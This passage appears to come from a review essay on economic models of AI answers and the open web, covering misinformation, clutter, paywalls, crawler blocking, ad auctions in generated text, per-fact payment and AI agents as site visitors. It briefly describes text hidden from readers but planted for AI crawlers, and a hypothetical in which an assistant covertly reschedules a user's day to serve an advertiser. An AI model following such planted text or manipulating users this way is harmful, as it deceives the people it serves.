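The economist Wei Li, in *Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms"* (2025), finds the framework clean but asks how large the effects might be. Without even rough values for the main quantities, a reader cannot tell which matters most. Li also asks for a threshold that separates the readers AI takes away from those it adds, because an AI answer that mentions a newspaper may make people want more news.

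In the truth-only formula, output depends on the share of reading time that producers keep, multiplied by how much readers want new content. If AI diverts a fifth of reading time, demand has to rise by a quarter for output to hold steady. If it diverts half, demand has to double. The formula leaves out any later effect on costs.

Li would also replace the split between truth and lies with a scale of quality, and let readers decide whether checking is worth the effort. Both changes would bring the model closer to the ordinary web. A careless page about balancing wheels is rarely a lie, but it may be correct yet padded and missing the one step that matters. An experienced driver might notice this halfway down. Readers who have been fooled a few times may also start checking, which would move them from the uninformed group to the informed one as falsehood spreads.

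The largest omission is probably reputation. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet assume that what a producer publishes today doesn't affect its profits tomorrow, so a newspaper caught inventing a story loses no future profits. They say reputation might be an important extension, and cite field evidence that worry about AI misinformation raises demand for the most trusted outlets. Li treats reputation and legal liability as additions to the cost of lying. In the worked example, these additions would have to raise that cost from 30% to just over 50% of the cost of truth to restore a truth-only web.

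That might be easy for a newspaper, which expects to be publishing under the same name in ten years, but it is much harder for someone who runs a thousand anonymous sites and can abandon any of them. Li therefore suggests separate policies for outlets with some proof of where their material comes from and for channels without it. Reputation could keep known outlets honest but have very little effect on the unfamiliar sites people find through search.

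The model also leaves out subscriptions, which Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet set aside as a business with widely recognised limits. If mostly informed readers subscribed, A would rise relative to B. At θ = 0.3, truthful content would earn more once informed readers brought in more than 2.3 times as much as uninformed ones. But a paywall would keep many uninformed readers from seeing that content, and analysing the choice between advertising and subscriptions would require a different kind of model.

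### Good pages that become harder to find

Cheap content can do harm even if it deceives nobody. In a model from January 2026 by Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, people know what they are buying, but every machine-made item adds to the clutter that they have to search through. A consumer's satisfaction is

taste for quality × quality − price − β × ln(1 + ηD).

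D is the amount of machine-made content, η scales it, and β measures how much clutter bothers people. The last term applies even to someone who buys only human work. A producer who adds another item bears almost none of the harm from the extra clutter, so producers together add too much, just as too many drivers enter a crowded road.

On the supply side, human work costs steadily more as its quality rises. AI produces work cheaply up to a quality ceiling but can't exceed it at any price. People whose work would be only slightly better than the ceiling can't charge enough extra to cover their costs, so they either use AI or leave the market. This produces a gap that Zhang and Zhang call the "middle-class hollow", with cheap machine-made work below it and expensive human work above. They put AI's creative quality at 65% of a human's as of late 2025. As models improve, the ceiling and the gap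 both move up.

In their main example, welfare rises by 261%. The share of consumers who buy anything goes from 14.4% to 48.2%, because AI offers something to people who could not afford human work. Human creators do worse, with their price falling from 2.32 to 2.00 and their market share from 14.4% to 12.8%, which together cut their revenue by about 23%. (The prices and shares imply that the average price fell by about 42%, not the 72% that Zhang and Zhang report.)

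More AI content lowers total welfare only if people are sensitive enough to clutter. In the paper's charts, welfare keeps rising with the amount of AI content when β, the sensitivity to clutter, is 0.5. At intermediate values of β, welfare rises and then falls, and at 2.5 or more it falls steeply.

They suggest, less convincingly, that the people who care most about quality may leave the market. Their formula gives these people the most value from any given item and everybody the same penalty for clutter, so those who care most should be the last to leave.

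The model is also a poor guide to the free web in one important respect, because most of its gains come from lower prices and readers of free pages already pay nothing. These readers can still gain from pages on subjects that were never worth a writer's time. But they face all of the clutter without benefiting from the price cut, so the balance for an advertising-funded web is likely to be worse than the 261% suggests.

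Zhang and Zhang also simulate the transition, with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers. The number of active human creators falls almost to zero, then recovers to about 18% of the original group. This result is not a forecast of how many writers will survive, because Zhang and Zhang chose the settings with a search procedure that looked for cases in which some humans survived and penalised those in which everyone left early.

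One proposed remedy is a tax on each machine-made item, and another is a label proving that a person made the work. The label would help only people who look for it, but they would have far fewer items to search through.

### Paying for what machines rarely make

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) studies another option, regulation through compensation, for a platform that pays its creators but cannot tell human work from AI output. Creators can make content by hand to their own taste, at a cost, or have a model generate it for free. The model's output follows the patterns of its training rather than what readers want, so it oversupplies some niches and undersupplies others. Quality here means how well the available content matches what people are looking for.

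Suppose half of a platform's users want pictures of common dog breeds and half want rare ones, but a model draws common breeds 80% of the time. If everyone uses the model, the engagement formula (with its exponent at 0.5) gives about 5% less than a perfect match would. The difference in earnings between niches is much larger. On a scale where a perfectly matched picture earns 1, a common-breed picture earns 0.79 and a rare-breed picture earns 1.58. After the platform takes 30%, creators get 0.55 and 1.11.

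An enthusiast who can photograph a rare breed at a cost of 0.50 would make a profit of 0.61. Using an AI model without specifying what to draw earns 0.66 on average, so the enthusiast does that instead. If the platform adds a bonus of 0.10 to any picture that earns more than 1, the photographer always gets it, while someone using the model gets it only one time in five. Photography then earns 0.71 and the model 0.68, so the enthusiast returns to photography. The platform doesn't have to detect AI, because high earnings show which kinds of picture the model undersupplies.

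Chaimanowong shows that such a scheme can raise the platform's profit, but not always. In this example, the bonus costs the platform at least 0.02 per picture, since a fifth of the pictures qualify even when a model drew them all. Perfect matching would raise the platform's 30% cut by only about 0.015. To profit from the bonus, a platform would need a larger mismatch, or a smaller bonus that still changed people's decisions.

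The open web has no single platform that could run such a scheme. An advertising network like AdSense comes closest, because it already pays millions of sites and tracks what each page earns. But a bonus for high earnings rewards whatever is scarce and popular, which can include false stories.

Payment from an AI company would not necessarily favour original work either. *Market Design for AI* (2026) models a single AI company that buys material from human creators. The most original creators reduce their effort furthest below what would be best for society, even though their work adds something the others' doesn't. Letting AI companies take everything for free does no better in this model, because it cannot sustain the incentive to create.

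### When AI raises quality

Readers could gain more from better AI summaries than they lose when the summaries cause pages to disappear. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet account for this by measuring the information a typical person can draw on as the total stock multiplied by the share that is easy to reach. If AI raises that share from 50% to 70%, people are better off unless the stock shrinks by more than about 29%. An early survey of user satisfaction would not capture the loss, because the stock shrinks gradually while the benefit of easier access is immediate.

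*Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online* (Krasowski, 2026) gives conditions under which the gains from AI outweigh the losses. In its model, people choose between websites and a chatbot that combines what the websites contain. Creators set up a site only if its expected traffic covers the cost. The chatbot takes traffic away from sites, but AI also makes them cheaper to publish. The number of sites stays the same when the percentage saved on costs equals the percentage of users who choose the chatbot. For example, if the chatbot takes 40% of users, the number of sites is unchanged if publishing becomes 40% cheaper, but falls by a quarter if it becomes only 20% cheaper.

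Krasowski then looks at the average quality of the information people consume from the chatbot and websites combined. While the chatbot is weak, improving it lowers this average, because it draws people away from good sites and gives them little in return. Cheaper publishing also lowers the average, by letting in sites that were not good enough to survive before. Once the chatbot is capable enough, both changes raise the average, because a better chatbot gives better answers and each additional site gives the chatbot more material to draw on. Beyond a further threshold, people consume better information than they would if AI did not exist.

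With 100 sites, no change in costs and plausible-looking values for the other parameters (3 for the spread of quality among sites and 1 for users' differences in taste), Krasowski's formula puts that threshold at about 1% of users, above which quality is higher than it was before the chatbot. A decline that short would hardly be worth worrying about. But the result depends on the assumption that the chatbot gets better with every site it can read, however poor the site is. Krasowski acknowledges that developers try to keep low-quality material out of training, and calls the form of the assumption "extremely convenient".

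The model also leaves out time. Nothing in it goes out of date, so it fits a subject like wheel balancing better than news. The proof that a strong enough chatbot raises quality also assumes that users respond strongly to differences in quality, so it doesn't apply if they mostly choose by habit or appearance.

In other models quality can rise, though on narrower grounds. Peyronnet mentions one by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI takes over easy tasks and training on people's contributions can raise overall quality. Chaimanowong cites one by Gao, Wang and Huang in which content quality can rise while creativity and welfare fall. The average page could therefore improve while people like the web less, for instance because many pages have become similar.

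### Whether the decline is a trap

A bad equilibrium is a trap only if a better state could also last under the same costs and technology, and something prevents people from reaching it one at a time. A model that ends in a bad equilibrium doesn't show this by itself, because equilibrium only means that nobody gains by changing course alone, which can also be true of a thriving web. The decline may instead follow from new costs, so that the web gets worse when false stories become cheap to produce and recovers if they become expensive again.

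Traps usually arise when one person's good behaviour makes good behaviour more worthwhile for others. In any single period, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model works the opposite way. The more other producers publish, the less each new item earns, because readers' time grows more slowly than supply. If most producers stopped reporting the news, reporting would become more profitable for the rest. For given costs and demand, there is therefore only one equilibrium for the total amounts of true and false content. The 82% of false content in the worked example is a decline rather than a trap, because the same costs and demand could not sustain a better outcome.

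Over longer periods their model does contain a trap. They assume that reporting gets cheaper when there is already a stock of information to build on, and is prohibitively expensive when there is none. A society with plenty of information can afford to replace what goes out of date, but once the stock has run down, reporting is too expensive and the stock shrinks further. The same conditions can therefore sustain either a web with plenty of information or a web with none.

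Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet draw their diagrams with illustrative values, which show how this works. When producers' own sites get 80% of reading time, the healthy stock is about 6.2 units, and the system recovers from any shock that leaves it with more than 1.5. At 60%, the healthy stock is only a fifth lower, at 5.0, but the system needs more than 2.1 to recover. Below about 50%, there is no healthy state and the stock drains away. Once it has gone, giving producers back their readers would not restore it.

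The web in this trap ends up empty, which is different from the low-quality equilibrium that people fear. In the version with falsehoods, the cost of making them depends on the same stock of truth, so false content dies out too. Whether this could happen depends on an assumption about what reporting costs when almost nobody knows anything, which is far from present experience. The nearest real example may be the closure of a local news site, when its reporters' contacts and archives are lost.

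*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, presents a related model of people's own effort to learn. It gives the example of a physician who works through a difficult diagnosis and, as a by-product, adds a little to medical knowledge. If AI makes that effort seem unnecessary, shared knowledge shrinks and the AI's advice gets worse. But knowledge collapses only if people cut their effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs. People who enjoy solving problems and write about them afterwards, such as a mechanic investigating a strange noise, provide some protection against this.

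In Peyronnet's model, search engines can get trapped because the more value they keep without sending visits back, the less money there is to renew the pages they depend on. Sending more visits brings the pages back up to a certain threshold, past which the stock of pages dies out. In one numerical example, the threshold is reached when search engines keep about 74% of the value, and the stock falls by almost two thirds before any publisher blocks the crawlers. Average quality is still unchanged at that point.

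With four or more equally large engines in that example, it is an equilibrium for all of them to take everything. If one of the four stopped entirely, the average share taken would still be 75%, too high for the pages to recover, so that engine would gain nothing in the long run. All four would do better if they held back together. This meets the requirements for a trap, but it depends on the number of engines. Google has most of the search market, so if it alone stopped, the average would fall by far more than a quarter.

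*An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (Chujyo, Okada and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to modelling a low-quality equilibrium, though it barely mentions AI. Producers choose whether to take care over their content, and readers choose whether to be selective. Care costs money, selecting takes effort, and every view earns the producer the same amount. A web of careless producers and indifferent readers is always stable, because producers gain nothing from taking care when no reader is selective, and readers gain nothing from selecting when no producer takes care.

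Whether a better web can exist beside it depends on the readers. If each of them can look at a share s of everything published, it requires

number of items × s × (1 − s) × extra benefit of a careful item > effort of selecting.

One of the paper's examples has 20 producers and 100 readers, and each reader looks at half of the items. A careful item is worth 3 more than a careless one, and being selective reduces a reader's payoff by 2. The left-hand side of the condition is therefore 15, so a better state exists, in which 93% of producers take care although only about 4% of readers are selective at any time. A few selective readers can support a lot of good work because they give their attention to the producers who take care.

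With the same numbers, the bad state is hard to escape. If one of the 20 producers starts taking care, a selective reader gains 1.5 for an effort of 2, so no reader searches and the producer gives up. With two careful producers, the gain is 3 and searching becomes worthwhile, but the two would have to keep taking care until about four of the 100 readers had become selective. If clutter raised the effort of selecting from 2 to 10, searching would be worthwhile only with at least seven careful producers. Above 15, only the bad state would remain.

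Chujyo and colleagues tentatively suggest that generative AI makes selecting material harder by flooding people with it. AI could also make selection easier if an assistant did it for them. But careful producers survive in this model because selective readers visit them, and they would lose those visits if an assistant used their pages to answer questions without sending readers to them.

The model includes neither advertisers nor a search company, and either might end the low-quality equilibrium. Advertisers could make careful work profitable before readers changed their habits, and a search company could select content for all readers at once.

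## Economic models in which sites close, charge or lose their advertising to assistants

A publisher that loses visits to AI answers can charge its readers, block crawlers or demand payment from AI companies instead of staying on the open web and earning less. Economists and computer scientists have modelled when each option is profitable, and where the advertising money goes once assistants and AI agents do much of the reading.

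### When a paywall earns more than advertising

Suppose a site has 40,000 readers who make 100,000 visits a month. At $10 per thousand visits, advertising brings in $1,000. If the site instead charged $5 a month and 0.4% of its readers subscribed, 160 people would pay a total of $800, so the site stays free. Now suppose AI answers take away 40% of the visits but none of the 160 readers who would pay. Advertising revenue falls to $600, while subscriptions would still bring in $800, so the site would earn more behind a paywall.

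A paywall pays when

paying readers × monthly price > visits × revenue per thousand visits ÷ 1,000.

In this example, that happens once a fifth of the visits have gone. AI answers have made advertising less profitable without making the paywall any more attractive to readers. Even with the paywall, the site earns $200 less than it used to, and it turns away nearly everyone who still visits.

The example leaves out a lot, and much of it would make the paywall less profitable. If payment fees and customer service took 10%, the $800 would become $720. If 5% of subscribers cancelled each month and nobody replaced them, after six months the paywall would earn less than the $600 from advertising. New subscribers usually start as casual visitors, and the site has lost many of those to AI answers. A site may earn more by keeping most pages free and charging for a few. If that preserved $500 of advertising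 revenue and half of the subscribers, it would bring in $900.

AI browsers may also get past the paywall. Columbia Journalism Review reports that *MIT Technology Review*, *National Geographic* and many other publishers load the full article and then cover it with a request to subscribe. A person can't read the covered text, but an AI browser can, and in the site's records it looks like an ordinary visitor using Chrome. Some of the 160 might then cancel their subscriptions and let an assistant read for them.

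However, the 0.4% would rise if competing sites also put up paywalls, because readers would have fewer free alternatives. One site's paywall can therefore make a paywall more profitable for the next site, at least until readers turn to AI answers instead.

Peyronnet, whose model of search engines using up the pages they depend on appeared in the previous section, gives a general version of this comparison:

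income if open = r × (1 − e) × θ

income if closed = ω × θ − κ.

Here θ is the publisher's quality, from 0 to 1, and e is the share of a page's value that the search engine keeps. Full search traffic pays r per unit of quality, while subscriptions, licences and a direct audience pay ω. Closing has a fixed cost, κ. "Closed" means closed only to crawlers.

The best publishers start to close when e rises above

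1 − (ω − κ) ÷ r.

In Peyronnet's numerical example, r is 1, ω is 0.6 and κ is 0.3, which puts the threshold at 70%. The alternatives pay better per unit of quality once the engine keeps 40%, but the advantage doesn't cover the fixed cost until the engine keeps 70%. Peyronnet calls the range between 40% and 70% the "dead zone". If quality is evenly spread, a quarter of publishers have closed by the time the engine keeps 80%, and half when it keeps everything.

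If few sites had closed so far, that would therefore be poor evidence that sites will stay open, since publishers could be anywhere in the dead zone. Closures would also start earlier if blocking cost less, beginning at 50% if κ fell from 0.3 to 0.1. Blocking does seem to have some cost. Peyronnet reports that *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that large publishers lost traffic when they blocked AI crawlers.

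The prospect of losing the best sites can restrain a search engine. With the values above, a single engine that cared only about the quality of today's answers would stop at 70%, because beyond that point the loss of departing sites would harm its answers by more than it gained. Three such engines of equal size would keep going, since each would gain by taking a little more than the others, until the better half of publishers had closed. Engines that plan for the long run can settle lower, at 54% for a single engine and 69% for five, and no publisher closes. In this model, closures therefore result mainly from competition between short-sighted engines.

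### Blocking alone and blocking together

Suppose ten sites explain wheel balancing equally well, and an AI company earns $1,000 a month from answers on the subject. If one site blocks the company's crawler, the company can answer just as well from the other nine, so it loses almost nothing. The site that blocked it loses the chance to be mentioned and linked to in those answers.

Wolters Kluwer's *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won't Help* applies this reasoning to Google. A publisher that withholds its pages from AI Overviews doesn't get its visitors back, because Google still shows an AI Overview above the links, and competing publishers get whatever visits the citations bring. The opt-out that Britain's competition authority required Google to offer may therefore change little if each publisher decides alone. Google plans to extend it worldwide, according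 to Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use*.

If all ten sites blocked the crawler, the company would have no answer to sell, and the sites together could ask for up to $1,000. But their agreement would be fragile, because the company could offer any one site $200 to break it. That is twice the site's equal share of the $1,000, and the company would still keep $800.

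Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, study a similar problem on a platform that hosts creators' work and generates AI content from whatever they agree to share. The AI content competes with the creators for attention. The platform pays a fixed fraction of its AI revenue to those who share, in proportion to what they contribute. A creator gains by sharing if that fraction is larger than

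own content ÷ (all creators' content + α × content shared by others),

where α measures how well the AI uses the material it gets.

For example, suppose five creators hold 5%, 10%, 20%, 25% and 40% of the content, α is 1, and the audience's attention is worth $1,000. The platform offers 19% of its AI revenue. At first only the two smallest creators accept. Their content makes the AI a competitor to everyone, which lowers the third creator's threshold from 20% to 17.4%, so that creator accepts too. The fourth creator's threshold then drops from 25% to 18.5%, and it also accepts. The largest creator would need more than 25%, so it refuses.

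The five now earn $696 between them instead of $1,000. The four who shared each earn about a quarter less, and the one who refused earns over a third less. Nobody can do better by changing course alone, yet all five would be better off if none had shared. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. They also show, under fairly general assumptions about costs, that the payment needed to get everyone to share can be very small when there are many creators, as there would be with millions of small websites.

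Creators on this platform stay visible even if they refuse to share, so none would share without payment. Google has had more bargaining power, because a site that refused its crawler disappeared from search.

Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* argues that publishers have more bargaining power than they use, because AI systems need a constant supply of good human work. That is true of publishers as a group, but the ten sites show why it can be false of each one individually. The exceptions are publishers with material nobody else has. Unlike a site about wheels, a newspaper with its own reporters in a war zone can bargain alone.

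Giving sites a stronger legal right to refuse wouldn't be enough either, according to *Market Design for AI*. A dominant AI company can still offer each creator a low price, and it gains more from paying less than it loses when the creators put in less effort. The paper proposes an intermediary that negotiates for all creators at once and divides the money according to what each adds. In the model this restores the best level of effort, but it assumes the intermediary knows how much effort everyone makes and what their work is worth. A real intermediary would have to estimate both, and its members would have an incentive to exaggerate them.

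Joint refusal also carries a legal risk, because competition law generally forbids businesses to fix prices together. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) warns that fear of breaking the law may stop people from organizing at all, and calls on American regulators to say that such bargaining is lawful. Singh and Scott Morton consider both a limited form of collective bargaining and a price set by a court or regulator. With a regulated price, sites would not need to maintain an agreement among themselves, but somebody would have to work out what a page is worth to an AI answer.

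The AI company may have its own reasons to limit how many visits it diverts from sites. In *Do AI Overviews Benefit Search Engines?*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe how diverting visits could discourage good writing, drive users away and so reduce a search engine's long-run profit.

### Whether an AI answer should carry an advertisement

An assistant that shows an advertisement earns money now but may lose the user later. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model this as a choice the operator makes at every question from a user who doesn't pay. The operator should show an advertisement when

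ad revenue × chance that the user reads the answer ≥ β × (user's future value after an answer without advertising − user's future value after an answer with it).

The future value covers later advertising and the profit from a subscription, allowing for the chance that the user stops coming. The operator gives the future a weight of β, which is between 0 and 1. The cost of generating the answer is the same with or without an advertisement, so it doesn't affect the immediate comparison.

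Suppose an advertisement would reduce a user's future value by 10 cents, β is 0.95, and the user has a 90% chance of reading the answer. The right-hand side is 9.5 cents, so the advertisement has to earn nearly 11 cents to be worth showing. An advertisement shown with a question about car insurance might earn 50 cents and would be worth showing, while one shown with a question about why a wheel wobbles might earn only five cents and would not.

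Zhang and colleagues prove how the cutoff moves as conditions change:

| Change | The operator shows | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The question is worth more to advertisers | More advertising | The immediate payoff is larger |
| The user dislikes advertisements more | Less | Each one does more to drive the user away |
| An answer without advertising impresses the user more | Less | It does more to win a future subscriber |
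| The operator cares more about the future | Less | Lost users and subscribers weigh more heavily |
| Rival assistants improve | Less | Fewer people read the answer, and users are harder to keep |
| Free answers cost more to generate* | Less | Moving the user to a subscription saves more |
| Subscribers' answers cost more to generate* | More | A new subscriber brings less profit |
| The subscription price rises* | Less | A new subscriber brings more revenue |

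\* For a user who is one good answer away from subscribing.

The simulation covered 500 users over 20 periods. An operator that always showed advertisements earned more at first, but lost users faster and gained fewer subscribers. Switching later to answers without advertising did not recover what it had lost. One offsetting effect in the main model is that people who have seen more advertising are quicker to pay for a subscription.

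Zhang and colleagues say that an operator's total payoff can be higher when advertising is less lucrative, because the operator is less tempted away from building subscriptions. This result is misleading because it can only happen to an operator that chooses badly. If advertising became more lucrative, an operator following the best policy could behave as before and earn at least as much.

The cutoff rule supports the view that competition would limit advertising in assistants, but it isn't a forecast of how much there will be. The parameters are assumed, and rival assistants appear only as a more or less attractive alternative and don't choose their own advertising in response.

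The model does not include websites, and an assistant with little advertising could still do them a lot of harm. Advertisers pay most to appear near the questions above the cutoff, such as those about insurance, flights and tyres. An assistant could leave nine answers in ten free of advertising and still take much of the money that used to pay for pages on those subjects. The ad-free answers would also keep readers away from websites, without earning money for anyone.

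### Selling space in text that does not exist yet

A search company can auction a place beside its results because the advertiser writes the advertisement and knows where it will appear. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) points out that the value to an advertiser of appearing in a generated answer depends on words the language model hasn't written when advertisers bid. A tyre company would pay to have an assistant mention that its tyres grip well in rain, but not to have it call them a cheap alternative to better ones. The paper proposes a system with separate parts for modifying the answer, collecting bids, predicting the results and choosing a winner.

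*Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) proposes selling the answer one segment at a time. Before the language model writes each segment, an auction picks an advertiser, and the model receives that advertiser's document as source material. Another version picks several winners and combines their documents for the model to work into the text. Advertisers therefore buy influence over a passage but don't control its exact wording.

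In *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026), ordinary material competes with the advertisements for each segment. The chance that the assistant writes a particular segment is

q₀ × (chance of writing it from ordinary material) + q₁ × (chance of writing it from the first advertisement) + …

and so on for every advertiser. The weights add up to 1. If a tyre company has a weight of 0.2 and a garage chain 0.1, the next segment has a 70% chance of coming from ordinary material. The design problem is how far bids should shift these weights, since more weight on advertisements raises revenue and moves the answer further from what the model would have written anyway.

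The auction must also ensure that advertisers do best by bidding what a place is worth to them, and that none loses money by taking part. With a single place, the textbook method is to charge the winner the second-highest bid. If the place is worth 50 cents to one company and 30 to another, the first wins and pays 30. It would still pay 30 if it bid 40, but if it bid 25 it would lose the place and a profit of 20 cents.

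Even when advertisers bid honestly, the assistant's text can mislead readers. Keeping it close to the model's usual output protects them only to the extent that the usual output is good. Running a separate auction for each segment creates another problem, because one tyre company could win three segments in a row. The third mention is probably worth less to the company than the first, but a reader may take the repetition as a sign that the assistant strongly recommends those tyres.

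In *Ads Are Coming to AI and None of Us Are Ready*, Marchese (2025) imagines an assistant's owner selling results as well as sentences. The owner promises a restaurant chain that 100,000 people will try its new burger in a week, and the assistant reschedules a user's gym session to make time for one. Marchese, a longtime advertising executive, wants advertising to be clearly identified as such. His example also shows a weakness in the cutoff rule, which restrains an operator only because users notice advertisements and get tired of them. Influence that users don't notice would bring in money without driving them away, at least until they found out.

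None of these auctions pays the websites behind the ordinary material. That needs a separate system.

### Paying by the fact

Several companies already let websites charge AI crawlers for each visit, but an AI answer may use only one sentence from a page, so a price per page is a poor measure of what it uses. In *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026) propose paying for each distinct fact or comment instead. About half of them work at Microsoft, which announced its own marketplace for publishers' content in February 2026.

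In this system, a language model breaks every article into short statements. News statements record events, such as a vote or an attack, and commentary statements record opinions, reactions or context. The system merges statements that mean the same thing and records who published each one and when. An assistant then writes its answers from these statements and notes which ones it used, which makes it possible to look up whom to pay. The statements also save the AI company money because the language model has less to read. In the paper's test, they took up 54% less space than full articles.

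Someone still has to decide how to divide the payment. Suppose an answer earns publishers 10 cents in total and uses ten statements, so each statement is worth a cent, and 20 publishers carried one of them. Mobius and colleagues compare three rules:

- Equal sharing gives each of the 20 publishers a twentieth of a cent.
- Payment for being first gives the whole cent to the publisher that reported it earliest.
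- Payment for being indispensable looks at the whole answer. It imagines adding publishers in random order, and pays whichever one completes the set of statements.

All three rules are versions of the Shapley value, a method from game theory that pays each member of a group the average of what they add when the members join in random order. The rules differ in what counts as adding something. Under equal sharing, a publisher adds a statement if nobody before it in the random order had it, while under payment for being first, only the original publisher counts as adding it.

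Mobius and colleagues tested the rules on 1,974 questions that people asked a search engine on one day in June 2026 about the war between the United States and Iran. The articles came from 1,375 publishers, and a statement used in an answer had appeared, on average, in 22 of them. The team classed 137 publishers as "premium", meaning established outlets that do a lot of their own reporting.

| | Equal sharing | Paid for being first | Paid for being indispensable |
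|---|---|---|---|
| Share going to premium publishers | 42% | 46–50% | 50% |
| Share going to the top 50 publishers | 50% | 69% | 64% |
| Contributing publishers paid nothing | 0% | 35% | 12% |

Splitting payment equally among the outlets that carry the same statement rewards commentary more than reporting. An average news statement appeared in 35 outlets and an average piece of commentary in fewer than six, so an outlet that breaks a story has to share the payment with many more others. Paying only the first outlet to publish corrects much of this, but leaves a third of the contributing publishers with nothing and so no reason to join.

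Rewarding the first publisher also depends on accurate timestamps, which are often missing. One specialized site ranked 95th under equal sharing but fourth when the rule rewarded being first. Mobius and colleagues attribute this to recorded times that sorted early and don't believe the site broke those stories. They also distrust the rule that rewards indispensability, because a publisher can become indispensable by printing what nobody else will repeat.

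None of the rules depends on whether a statement is true. The rule that rewards being first would pay the inventor of a story in full when an answer used it, because an invented story has only one original publisher. Mobius and colleagues reply that fabricated news is a tiny part of what people read, but that share was measured when inventing a fact did not earn a fee from an AI company.

The study divides a pot of money among sites but doesn't address the size of the pot, which matters more to a publisher. Suppose AI companies paid one cent per answer, the same as a visit earns in advertising, and 50 sites all gave the same instructions for balancing a wheel. If the sites shared the cent equally, each would need 50 answers to earn what one visit used to bring. A mechanic who had discovered a fault that nobody else had described would get the full cent for an answer about it. Payment by the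 fact could support new findings fairly well, while sites that clearly explain common knowledge would struggle. A heavily covered war probably has more duplication than most subjects, so the difference may be smaller elsewhere.

### Visitors that are not people

AI agents bring a site more visits, but people don't see its advertising during those visits. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) explains that an agent may request only a page's underlying code, without opening the page in a full browser, so the advertisements may not load. Platforms told the researchers that an agent working on one question can generate 20 times the traffic of a human user.

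Hasan, in *AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets*, models how the price of advertising changes when people send AI agents to websites. Each person who sends an agent saves time and has no reason to consider the effect on the sites. As more people do so, advertisers pay less for each visit, publishers earn less, and the market as a whole becomes less efficient. The title refers to Akerlof's model of the used-car market, with human attention in place of good cars.

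A simple example shows how sites with only human visitors can lose revenue to sites that agents also visit. Two sites each have 100,000 visits a month. All of the first site's visits are from people, but half of the second's are from agents. Advertisers will pay $10 per thousand human visits and nothing for visits from agents. If they can't tell the two apart, they will pay both sites the average value of a visit, $7.50 per thousand. The first site earns $750 instead of $1,000, and the second earns $750 instead of the $500 its human visits are worth.

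The first site would gain up to $250 a month by making visitors prove that they are human. It would then be a closed space, even if it charged nobody. Once it had left the pool, advertisers would cut the price they pay the second site to $5, and that site might then require the same proof. Advertisers could prevent this by getting better at detecting which visitors are human, because they could then pay the first site in full without its readers having to pass a test. Better detection would not replace the income lost from people who now send agents instead of visiting.

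Hasan finds that publishers can sometimes limit the damage by blocking or charging agents, but that this risks splitting up access to the web. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) is more critical of blocking, describing it as a rational response but "a symptom of architectural failure, not a solution".

An agent with a budget can decide thousands of times a day whether a page is worth the toll, which gives tolls one advantage over charging people a cent a page. If an agent opened 20 pages where a person would have opened one, a toll of a twentieth of a cent per page would raise as much as the human visit did. But the ten sites about wheel balancing would find it even harder to charge agents than people, because an agent can check all ten in seconds and use whichever is free. Tolls would work best for pages with no close substitute.

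The assumption that agents ignore advertisements is also too strong. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) reports tests of agents on pages with advertisements and paywalls, and uses the results to recommend ways to get agents to notice an advertisement, click on it and read it correctly. The agents worked from the top of a page and stopped at the first thing that met their needs, so position on the page mattered a great deal. In 30 attempts to find a coupon on the tenth screen of an endlessly scrolling page, no agent scrolled more than five times in a row. Newer agents may scroll further, but any agent that compares offers needs information about them, which an advertiser such as a tyre company will pay to supply.

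A website could sell that opportunity. Big Medium's *Publisher consider cutting off Google*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, describes how *Time* is helping advertisers place text that ordinary readers never see but AI crawlers might find. This would be a commercial version of Mark Riedl's hidden message to Bing. It could give sites some income from visitors that don't look at banner ads, but only as long as assistants fail to recognize the text as advertising. The assistants' operators have a strong motive to filter it out, since they would rather sell the tyre company an advertisement themselves.

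## Experiments on whether AI answers take visits from websites

The models in the last two sections start from an assumed loss of visits to AI answers. Measuring the real loss is difficult because Google chooses which searches get an AI Overview. It will probably show one to somebody who asks why a steering wheel shakes, but probably not to somebody who types a bank's name to log in. Those two people would click at different rates even if overviews did not exist. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that Americans clicked a result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one, but these figures don't show how much of the gap the overviews caused. Researchers can measure that effect with an experiment that hides the overview from people chosen at random.

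### Hiding the overview

For the experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) built a Chrome extension that recorded what people did on Google and could alter the results page as it loaded. In January 2026 they recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and those who kept the extension for two weeks earned a bonus.

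*AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), the plan registered before the study, set a target of about 1,500 people, but the study ended up with 1,065. The shortfall matters little for the main result, since Agarwal and Sen had calculated that 125 people per group would be enough to detect a five-percentage-point change in clicks. It does make comparisons between smaller groups of users or searches less reliable.

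The extension assigned people to three groups at random. The 396 people in the control group used Google as usual. The extension removed every AI overview for another 374 people and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. More than 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure whether there had been one, which means few of them can have changed their behaviour because they knew what the study was about.

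Even when the extension hid an overview, it recorded that Google had meant to show one, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of search in both groups.

| Per 100 searches for which Google produced an overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to other websites | 37 | 62 |
| Searches that led to no visit | 73 | 54 |
| Clicks on advertisements | 2 | 2 |

The first two rows come from the June 2026 revision, as reported by PPC Land, and the third comes from the April draft. The April figures were very similar, at 38 visits with the overview and 61 without.

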